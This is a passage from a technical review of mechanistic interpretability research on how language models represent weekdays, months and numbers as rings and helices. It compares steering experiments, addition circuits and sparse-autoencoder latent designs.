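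This kind of ring depends on the model having few dimensions relative to the number of features. In a synthetic version with twelve features correlated in a cycle, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a ring. With six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own axis. In the text version, the months also moved towards perpendicular directions as the number of dimensions grew. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours arrangements in which related words share directions.

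They call these features presence-coding because each one records whether something is there. A value-coding feature records a number, such as a coordinate, that a weighted sum of the activation can recover. In one example, a small network learned the compass direction from one US city to another. City pairs did not repeat, so co-occurrence could not produce a map, yet a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the activation directions that carry the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%.

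In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) found twelve latents for months of the year in a flat SAE with 131,072 latents. They had trained the SAE on embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. They entered the 366 dates of a leap year as short strings and kept only the strengths of the twelve latents. A principal component analysis of these strengths recovered the ring of dates, and it did not use the latents' decoder directions.

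The activation strengths must therefore encode some of the months' order. If every date activated only its own month's latent at the same strength, the twelve groups would be equally far apart, and nothing would make principal components place February next to January. Some dates must also activate the latents of other months. This result comes from a trained dictionary, but Peng and colleagues chose the twelve latents by inspection, and the result shows only that flat latents can represent a ring. The experiment does not show how the embedding model uses the dates.

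Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. A match suggests presence-coding, while a shape that appears without any correlation suggests value-coding. The test is not decisive for weekdays and months in a language model, because the words co-occur in a cycle and the model may also need their order for arithmetic. Either would produce a similar ring. Deleting the co-occurrences between months doesn't separate the two explanations either, because other seasonal words preserve the order.

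A clearer test would be to train a model on text that includes calendar questions but in which every month name is equally common near every other word. A ring in that model would have to come from the calculation. In an existing model, the best evidence would be inputs that occupy positions between two days or months, and later layers that treat those positions as intermediate values. There would be no reason to expect either from two separate features that happen to have similar directions.

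### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether moving activations along a curve changes a model's output more naturally than moving them in a straight line. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and took activations from layer 28 of 32. They reduced these to 64 dimensions, then averaged all activations with the same correct answer to get the centroids for the periodic splines described earlier. Each spline is fitted to a labelled concept and is not a learned dictionary latent.

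A second curve was fitted through the model's average output probabilities. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activation centroids matched less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

Steering from one day or month to another moved the activation through 50 points, either along the spline or along a straight line between the two centroids. Along the spline, the resulting probabilities strayed from the output curve by an average of 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months. Along the straight line, the averages were 0.93 and 1.09. A move along the spline from Monday to Thursday passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in turn. The straight line cut through the middle of the ring, and probability jumped between days that were not neighbours.

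They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the output follow its own curve. For weekdays, the resulting path had an R² of 0.77 with the activation spline, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For months, the figures were 0.75 and 0.32. Results in both directions support the idea that the ring at this layer is closely linked to the model's answers.

The link does not show that the points between neighbouring days have meanings of their own. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes through the centroid of each day in between, so a chain of short straight lines through the same centroids, which flat latents can produce, might work almost as well.

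### Seven states around a ring

Gupta and colleagues tested the arcs between neighbouring days in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Using the same spline-fitting method, they steered the weekday token at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Moving at an even pace around the ring changed the output little near each day and quickly between days, so a full turn changed it in seven steps.

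They also measured how strongly layer 28 responds to a very small change at layer 2. This sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day. The minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The table gives the sensitivity between days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
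| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The pattern is strong along the ring and modest in other directions, and in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. Part of it comes from the model raising and lowering the scores of the weekday names themselves, but the seven peaks remained when the team removed those names from the output. The interpretation is less certain because, although earlier studies found low sensitivity where activations naturally occur, Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that it may not always identify such regions. A model could also represent a continuous position at layer 2 and later round it to the nearest day. Testing which positions real inputs occupy avoids this problem.

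The arcs may represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues found that, at layer 30 of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with clock times, measuring each position as an angle in the plane of the second and third principal components. The shifts went in the expected directions but never exceeded 6.3 degrees. If each day filled a seventh of the ring, its first and last hours would each lie about 26 degrees from its middle.

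Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. The weekday plane contained only 0.2% of the variation among the hourly averages. The team then gave the model sentences that stop just before naming an hour, such as one about a train leaving on Wednesday "at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the ring changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the ring that separates early from late changed the prediction by 1.8 hours towards early or 1.1 hours towards late. Later layers in this model do not seem to use the small shifts along the ring to determine the time.

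The arcs might instead represent uncertainty between two days. The main test used 6,720 prompts covering every pair of days, ranging from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" through an even split to the reverse. The researchers read the activation at the final full stop, because at the first day's token the model has not yet processed the second. For days two or three apart, activations formed two groups, one in the direction of each day. Both groups moved towards the centre as the split became more even. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21% to 27% smaller than when the prompt was certain, but they were no closer to the middle of the arc. Neighbouring days lie too close together for the two groups to separate cleanly.

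The web text described earlier gave no sign of a third use, because most of its scatter between the days came from contexts that moved all seven days together.

The shared shift would be a problem for a circle latent that computes its position from only two components. If the context moves Monday by half the ring's radius, at right angles to Monday's direction and toward Tuesday, the angle changes by 27 degrees. That is past the midpoint between the two days on an evenly spaced ring, so the latent would encode Tuesday instead. To prevent this, other latents would have to account for the context first, or the encoder would have to use directions outside the plane.

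### Layer and prompt

Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth steering and Gupta and colleagues found steps in the same model, but they steered different tokens at different layers. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the final token of a question at layer 28, near the output, where a mixture of two activations turns almost directly into a mixture of two probabilities. Gupta and colleagues steered the name of a day at layer 2, and later layers can then shrink small differences near a day and enlarge those between days.

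To separate the effect of the layer from that of the prompt, Gupta and colleagues ran both kinds of steering on the arithmetic questions. Steering the day's name at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 was smooth. At layer 2, the sensitivity along the ring was 3.71 times as high between days as at the days for their ordinary sentences, and 3.56 times as high for the arithmetic questions. The layer and token therefore explain more of the disagreement than the wording does.

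What can be inferred from the output still depends on the prompt. The seven weekday names have 74% of the next-token probability in the arithmetic questions but 2% in the ordinary sentences, so a smooth change in the answer to a question about days may only mean that probability is moving from one name to the next. The effect of steering at each position in the question also depends on the layer. Steering at the day's name gave the right answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position never worked before layer 18 and reached 83% success by layer 31.

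Each centroid on the curve at the day's name averages sentences that mention the same day, while each centroid on the curve at the answer position averages questions that have the same answer. An SAE usually learns from one layer at a time, so a circle latent could reasonably describe answers late in the network and still add unused positions to the days that a text mentions.

### Three descriptions of the same inputs

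The values in the table below are calculated, because no trained dictionary supplies them. The calculation places the seven days evenly on a flat ring of radius one centred on the origin, with Monday at zero and Tuesday at 51.4 degrees. It ignores the offset that turns the ring into a cone. Each of the seven flat latents points at one day, and together they reconstruct each vector exactly with the lowest total strength. "Late on Monday" uses the largest measured shift, 6.3 degrees. "Monday or Tuesday" has two rows, one for a network that averages the two days and one for a network that keeps Monday's direction but shortens the vector by 24%, the middle of the measured range.

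| Input | Seven flat latents | Two-dimensional subspace latent | Circle latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monday" | Monday 1.00 | (1.00, 0.00) | Strength 1.00, position 0° |
| "Late on Monday" | Monday 0.91, Tuesday 0.14 | (0.99, 0.11) | Strength 1.00, position 6.3° |
| "Monday or Tuesday", average | Monday 0.50, Tuesday 0.50 | (0.81, 0.39) | Strength 0.90, position 25.7° |
| "Monday or Tuesday", Monday's direction | Monday 0.76 | (0.76, 0.00) | Strength 0.76, position 0° |

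All three descriptions reconstruct every vector in the table, and each can be calculated from either of the others, but a reader would naturally draw different conclusions from them. Evidence from Llama suggests that later layers do not use a position of 6.3 degrees as a time late on Monday, although it looks like one. With the flat latents, the same small shift looks like a weak trace of Tuesday, which is also misleading.

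An average of Monday and Tuesday is harder to interpret with a circle latent than with flat latents. The circle latent places it halfway between the days, the same position as midnight between them, and only its lower strength suggests uncertainty. The flat latents at least identify the two possible days. When the days are further apart, their sum can point to a third day, as described earlier, so neither kind of latent is reliable in a plane.

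In the last row, all three designs miss Tuesday entirely. If Llama treats neighbouring days as it treats days two or three apart, some sentences of this kind would give Monday and others Tuesday, both with a lower strength. The dictionary would need another latent to record that the day is uncertain, and one more for the hour in "late on Monday", because almost all the information about the hour lies outside the plane.

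### When a circle latent describes weekdays better

A circle latent is the better description when a later computation uses the order of the days. Adding two days then turns the position by 102.9 degrees, whatever the starting day. Flat latents need seven separate rules for the same step, one to move the strength from Monday to Wednesday, another from Tuesday to Thursday, and so on. The weekday edits in Mistral fit the circle description but do not prove it, because they did not test how the model gets from one day to another. A model that answers correctly may also use a different method. Llama, for example, converts months into numbers.

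The circle also gives a shorter description if the days lie close to a plane, because an offset and one harmonic need three decoder vectors instead of seven. This description leaves out any variation in the higher harmonics. If weekday names followed the same exponential law as the months in Karkada and colleagues' theory, the first harmonic would capture at most 66% of the variation among the days. Recovering the rest would take all seven coefficient vectors, so the description would no longer be shorter.

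For days that a text only mentions, seven flat latents are probably enough. The activations form seven clusters, and the positions between them do not appear to encode the time of day or uncertainty. A circle latent would still record the calendar order, but so would labels added to the flat latents after training. Restricting the circle to seven positions would keep the order without implying that positions between days have a meaning.

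With a trained circle latent, researchers could test directly whether positions between the days matter. They would round each position to the nearest day, put the reconstruction back into the model, and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they do not, the finer positions are unnecessary for that layer and set of texts. The test should include questions about days as well as ordinary sentences, since the results so far depend on where in the network, and at which token, the measurement is made.

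The same check may give a different result for the time of year. Dates and seasonal words can fall between the centres of two months, and the SAE on Gemini's embeddings recovered a ring of dates from twelve latents. If the activations of these latents change gradually through each month, and the model responds to that change, one position on a circle could replace a changing mixture of neighbouring month latents. Testing this would take more inputs than the twelve month names.

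## Numbers

A curve for whole numbers has many more points than one for the twelve months, and the last digit repeats as the numbers grow. Several studies have fitted curves to numbers in language models and tested whether the models use those curves to calculate. They used labelled values to fit every curve, and the only trained dictionary involved, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, has flat latents.

### A helix with four periods

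The first signs of regular cycles came from models doing addition. According to *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), the last 15 layers of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, raise and lower the scores of possible answers in waves with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vectors themselves. They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and found strong cycles with periods 2, 5 and 10 after its first layer. Over the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose in nearly a straight line. They therefore described the activation vector for a number a, apart from a constant, as

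γ(a) = aw + Σ (uₜ cos(2πa/T) + vₜ sin(2πa/T)), with T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100

Linear regression fits w and a pair of vectors, uₜ and vₜ, for each period. The curve is called a generalized helix because with only one period it would be an ordinary helix. The period of 100 was chosen partly because people write numbers in base 10.

The formula has nine terms, but only eight have any effect, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a. The linear term and the sine of period 100 have a correlation of −0.78 over one full cycle, so it is hard to separate their contributions with a regression.

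To test whether the models use this curve, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them addition problems with the wrong first number. They replaced the activation at that number's token with the helix's vector for the right number and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. The table shows the average rise in GPT-J at each method's best layer, as a percentage of the rise from putting in the whole activation. The alternatives to the helix are the four circles without the line, the activation's first nine principal components, and a degree-nine polynomial.

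| Task | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix restores 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 74% for nine principal components. The principal components capture at least as much variance as any other nine directions, so the helix must keep more of the variation that matters for addition. The circles alone restore 82%, so the line contributes little. The helix does worse than the principal components on three of the other tasks, which suggests that the activations hold information about numbers that the helix misses.

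The controls make overfitting unlikely. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched in the other 20%, it still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix's directions damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a helix with only the period of 100 to numbers that do not end in 3. The numbers left out each fell roughly where they should, with 93, for example, between 89 and 95.

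GPT-J seems to add two numbers, a and b, by combining a helix for each. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy both helices to the final token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate that step.

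A straight line alone would be too imprecise for adding numbers. A line fitted to GPT-J's number vectors had an R² of 0.997, but adding points on it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Over the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to give the wrong whole number.

### An addition module that also serves months

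The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found where Llama performs the addition (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). They prompted it to add numbers and to work out months, weekdays and hours after a given starting point. For each task, they looked for small subspaces where replacing that part of the activation with the same part from another prompt changes the answer predictably.

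The team traced all four tasks to the layer 18 MLP at the final token. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. Just before this MLP, the team could change the starting month, day or hour with over 95% success. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could change the answer instead.

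Llama calculates months by adding ordinary numbers and then converting the sum to a month, rather than by rotating around a circle of months. For six months after August, it computes 8 + 6 = 14 and converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues moved the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama answered "February". When they moved activations from questions about months into unrelated sums, Llama gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. These activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both stand for September.

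The conversion step seems to cause many of the errors. When Llama answered a months question wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the transferred activation still gave the correct sum 63% of the time. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports a similar weakness on a wider set of months questions. Llama answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of questions correctly over all sums up to 96.

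The sums lie on circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, whether the problem involves months, weekdays or plain numbers. Most of the layer 18 MLP's contribution to these sums comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of its total. The neurons fall into groups, and each group responds with one of the six periods and adds to the circle with that period, which is at right angles to the other circles. Switching off all 28 cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in this MLP cut it only to 86%.

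The rings for months and weekdays are present at the token that names the month or day, but the team couldn't reliably find the ring of answers at the final token until layers 22 to 25. At layer 18, a dictionary latent for the last digit of the sum would describe the calculation better than a latent for the month.

The weakest evidence comes from moving the circles directly. Feucht and colleagues changed the answers by turning all the relevant circles to a chosen sum, but they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* calls the account incomplete for this reason. Swapping activations between prompts is better evidence because it did not need this enlargement. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards, and it does not explain how Llama converts a sum into a month.

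### Where 47 lies on each circle

On a circle of period T, the number n has an angle of 360n/T degrees, minus any full turns. The helix has periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, so the angles for 47 are 180°, 144°, 252° and 169.2°. In order, these angles give the number's parity (odd), its remainder after division by 5 (2), its last digit (7) and its place between 0 and 99.

Adding two numbers adds their angles on each circle separately, with no carrying between circles. For 25, the angles are 180°, 0°, 180° and 90°. Adding these to the angles for 47 gives 0°, 144°, 72° and 259.2°, which are the angles for 72.

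A number's angle t on the circle of period 100 determines the other three angles, which are multiples of t. For 47, t is 169.2°.

| Period | Harmonic of the period-100 circle | Angle for 47 | Change if the position is off by half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 169.2° | 1.8° |
| 10 | 10 | 252° | 18° |
| 5 | 20 | 144° | 36° |
| 2 | 50 | 180° | 90° |

At a position halfway between 47 and 48, the parity angle is 90° away from its value at either number. The cosine that separates odd from even numbers is then zero, so the parity is lost. An error of one full unit swaps odd and even.

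The circles with shorter periods help distinguish neighbouring numbers, which are very close together on the circle of period 100. If all four circles have radius one, 47 and 48 are 0.06 apart at period 100, 0.62 at period 10, 1.18 at period 5 and 2 at period 2. In Llama, switching off just two neurons that handle parity moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Numbers ten apart, such as 47 and 57, have identical angles at periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ by only 36° at period 100. This fits GPT-J's mistakes, since 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that failures to carry caused these mistakes, and suspect the step that turns the helix into an answer.

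### Three encodings of one number

At least three dictionary designs can represent the same four circles. The table compares them for the number 47, assuming the circles have radius one and lie at right angles to one another. The table's values were calculated, not taken from trained dictionaries.

| | One circle latent with four harmonics | Four circle latents | One torus latent with four angles and products |
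|---|---|---|---|
| Output for 47 | One strength and 169.2° | Four strengths and four angles | One strength and four angles |
| Decoder vectors, with an offset in each latent | 9 | 12 | 81 |
| Total strength | 2 | 4 | 2 if the offset and products are zero |
| Easiest to read | The number itself | Parity, last digit and rough size | Effects of particular combinations |

A single position gives the number directly, and its decoder is small if the designer already knows to use harmonics 1, 10, 20 and 50. A general decoder that covers every harmonic up to 50 needs 101 vectors. A penalty on bending would also discourage the small circles, because its k⁴ factor makes the penalty 6.25 million times as large for harmonic 50 as for harmonic 1.

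Finding the right position is harder. At the same strength, a position off by half a unit leaves an error equal to 62% of the vector's squared length, but one off by exactly ten units leaves only about 10%, because three of the four circles still match. An encoder that starts by placing 47 at 57 would have to pass through much worse positions to reach the right one, and gradient descent rarely does that.

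Four separate circle latents avoid this problem and show the parts of the calculation. A reader has to combine them to recover the number, but combining them can correct for noise. For example, a last digit of 7 leaves ten candidates from 7 to 97, and the position on the period-100 circle identifies 47 if its error is less than 5 units, or 18°. The period-100 circle alone would need an error below 1.8° to identify 47.

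Separate latents use four places in the sparsity budget instead of one, and their total strength is twice as high. The design also doesn't force them to be consistent, so one could encode an odd number while another encodes a last digit of 8. Whole numbers occupy only two points on the parity circle and five on the period-5 circle. Flat latents could represent these points just as well, as they do for the last digits of years.

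A torus latent allows the effect of one angle to depend on another. If the period-5 angle also has a second harmonic, multiplying that harmonic's cosine by the parity cosine gives the cosine for the last digit. For 47, this is cos 180° × cos 288° = −0.31, which equals cos 252°. However, multiplying each of the two parity terms by each of the five terms for the remainder after division by 5 gives ten products, each with its own coefficient vector. That is as many vectors as there are digits, so a good fit would not be evidence for a torus.

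A single number sets all four angles, so the data follow one curve and most of the torus stays empty. Two independent angles arise when the model holds two numbers to add. Products would help in this case, and in 17 of Llama's 28 addition neurons, the MLP does multiply a reading of one number by a reading of the other. But this multiplication happens inside the neurons. Researchers could change the two inputs separately before that step, and the activation mainly holds the sum afterward.

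Separate circle latents therefore seem the best match for Llama's addition module, since different neurons supply different circles and not every task uses the long periods. The earlier comparison of shapes, which favoured ribbons and tori in the same three models, can't settle the choice because, as Kumar and colleagues note, their method does not identify which Fourier components or SAE latents produce a shape.

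### Counting characters in a line

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee and colleagues studied how a model tracks the number of characters since the last line break, a number that never appears in the text. A model needs this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line Claude 3.5 Haiku could predict the breaks with high probability.

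A dictionary of 10 million flat latents, trained without labels, contained ten that followed the character count, tiling it with overlapping ranges. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widened at higher counts. At most counts, two were active at once.

The average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, and the curve resembled a helix in the first three. A linear probe could still predict the count with an R² of 0.985, so a linear probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores a quantity along a line.

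The curve bends so much because the model must keep different counts apart in few dimensions. The researchers illustrate this with a ring of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours. Projecting the ring onto the five dimensions that best capture it makes it ripple. Vectors some distance apart become opposed, and more distant ones become slightly similar again. If similarity falls smoothly with distance, those five dimensions are a constant and two harmonics, so a Fourier decoder with K = 2 and an offset would produce the same ripples.

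Removing the curve's six-dimensional subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In a 42-character line, replacing the part of the activation in that subspace with the average for another character count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The two descriptions contain nearly the same information. At a count of 47, the latents for 35 to 55 and for 45 to 65 are both active, and their relative strengths indicate the count. In the curve description, the point on the curve nearest the activation gives the count, and *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* treats the activation's distance from the origin as the model's confidence. The ten flat latents reconstruct the curve closely, apart from slight kinks near each latent's direction.

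An interval latent with a cubic spline would give one position and one strength instead. It wouldn't save any decoder vectors here, because a spline of only seven pieces needs ten control vectors, but it would simplify the description of later steps. Attention heads detect the end of a line by rotating the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a fixed offset, with a similar curve for the line width. With flat latents, the same operation becomes a table of interactions between every count latent and every width latent.

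The position would still be approximate. Probes trained to classify the character count had a typical error of 5 characters, so a latent value of 47.3 would look more precise than it is.

Gurnee and colleagues argue for finding such curves without labels, partly because of the difficulties they had themselves. They first tried probes and interventions without looking at the dictionary, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, including one that mixed the current position with the line width. The flat latents helped them find the right ones. Fitting the curves then took a lot of researchers' time, and it works only for a quantity that someone can name and measure. A dictionary that learned the curves directly would remove the need to identify the quantities first and then fit the curves.

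### Quantities without a natural end

Like ages, character counts and prices do not wrap around, so they need an interval rather than a circle. The number helix is also an open curve. It includes a circle of period 100, on which 99 is next to 0, but its linear component keeps the two apart.

An interval latent needs a lowest and a highest position, even if the quantity has no upper limit. Suppose the encoder uses the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) from earlier and multiplies the result by 100. Then s must increase by 0.04 to move from 47 to 48, but by 0.70 to move from 98 to 99. Every number above 100 is encoded just below the highest position, so 250 and 1,000 are almost indistinguishable.

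Other designs fail differently outside the training range. A circle of period 100 gives 147 the same position as 47. A helix gives them the same angles and separates them only along its linear part, so it extrapolates correctly only if the linear trend continues. In GPT-J, the trend breaks at 100, where the first principal component jumps. Three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region, which a dictionary could represent with a second latent.

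When Feucht and colleagues moved the sum 14 from a months question into an addition problem in Llama, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose. This happened because all six periods divide 100, so the two numbers have the same angle on every circle. The team suggests that calendar questions never require Llama to represent the hundreds, because their sums are small.

Another choice is how to space the values. In *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models*, Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues start from the finding that models compress large numbers together, and examine whether this is because large numbers are rare in training text, using counts of the integers from 0 to 10,000. On an interval from 1 to 10,000 with equal spacing, 47 has a position of 0.005, and every two-digit number lies in the first 1%. With logarithmic spacing, 47 has a position of 0.42. The decoder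 can fit either scale, but an encoder with limited precision will separate small numbers much better on the logarithmic scale.

### Training a model towards a helix

In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Zhao (2026) added a second training loss that pulls the model's representation of each number towards an assigned point on a helix. For a model with 53 million parameters and little arithmetic in its training data, this raised accuracy on unseen additions, averaged over the course of training, from 18% to 70%. The gain held at every model size up to 1.07 billion parameters and grew with model size when the amount of data was fixed.

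The method also worked on a partly trained model. A checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B fine-tuned with the helix reached 90% accuracy about five times sooner than one fine-tuned without it, and its final accuracy was 100% instead of about 95%. Zhao found that the gain depends on using a regular shape that suits the calculation and applying it to the right tokens while the model is still learning the task.

Other results suggest that these shapes help with arithmetic. *FoNE* gives a model number vectors with two dimensions per digit, enough for one circle each, and reports higher accuracy with less training data than ordinary number tokens. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2026) reduced arithmetic errors by strengthening the waves already present in trained models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuning Llama on months questions sharpened its base-10 circles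 even when the training used only the answers.

These results do not show that an ordinary model stores a number as one feature with one position. In Zhao's experiment, the training loss specified both the helix and each number's place on it. The experiment compares training with an assigned helix to training with no assigned shape, so the gain does not show that a model would learn the helix without being given it. Some models are good at arithmetic without a helix. The number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, for example, do not follow the usual waves. When ordinary training does produce a curve, the statistics of text can be enough to create it, as with the months.

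The helix's vectors are sums of a line and four circles, so a dictionary can reconstruct them with either one interval latent or a flat latent and four circle latents. Training a model towards those vectors would give the same loss under either description. To tell the two descriptions apart, researchers would need inputs in which the parts vary separately, such as text that makes a number's last digit clear but leaves its size uncertain. If the digit circle stayed at full strength while the other parts shrank, several latents would describe the activations better than one.
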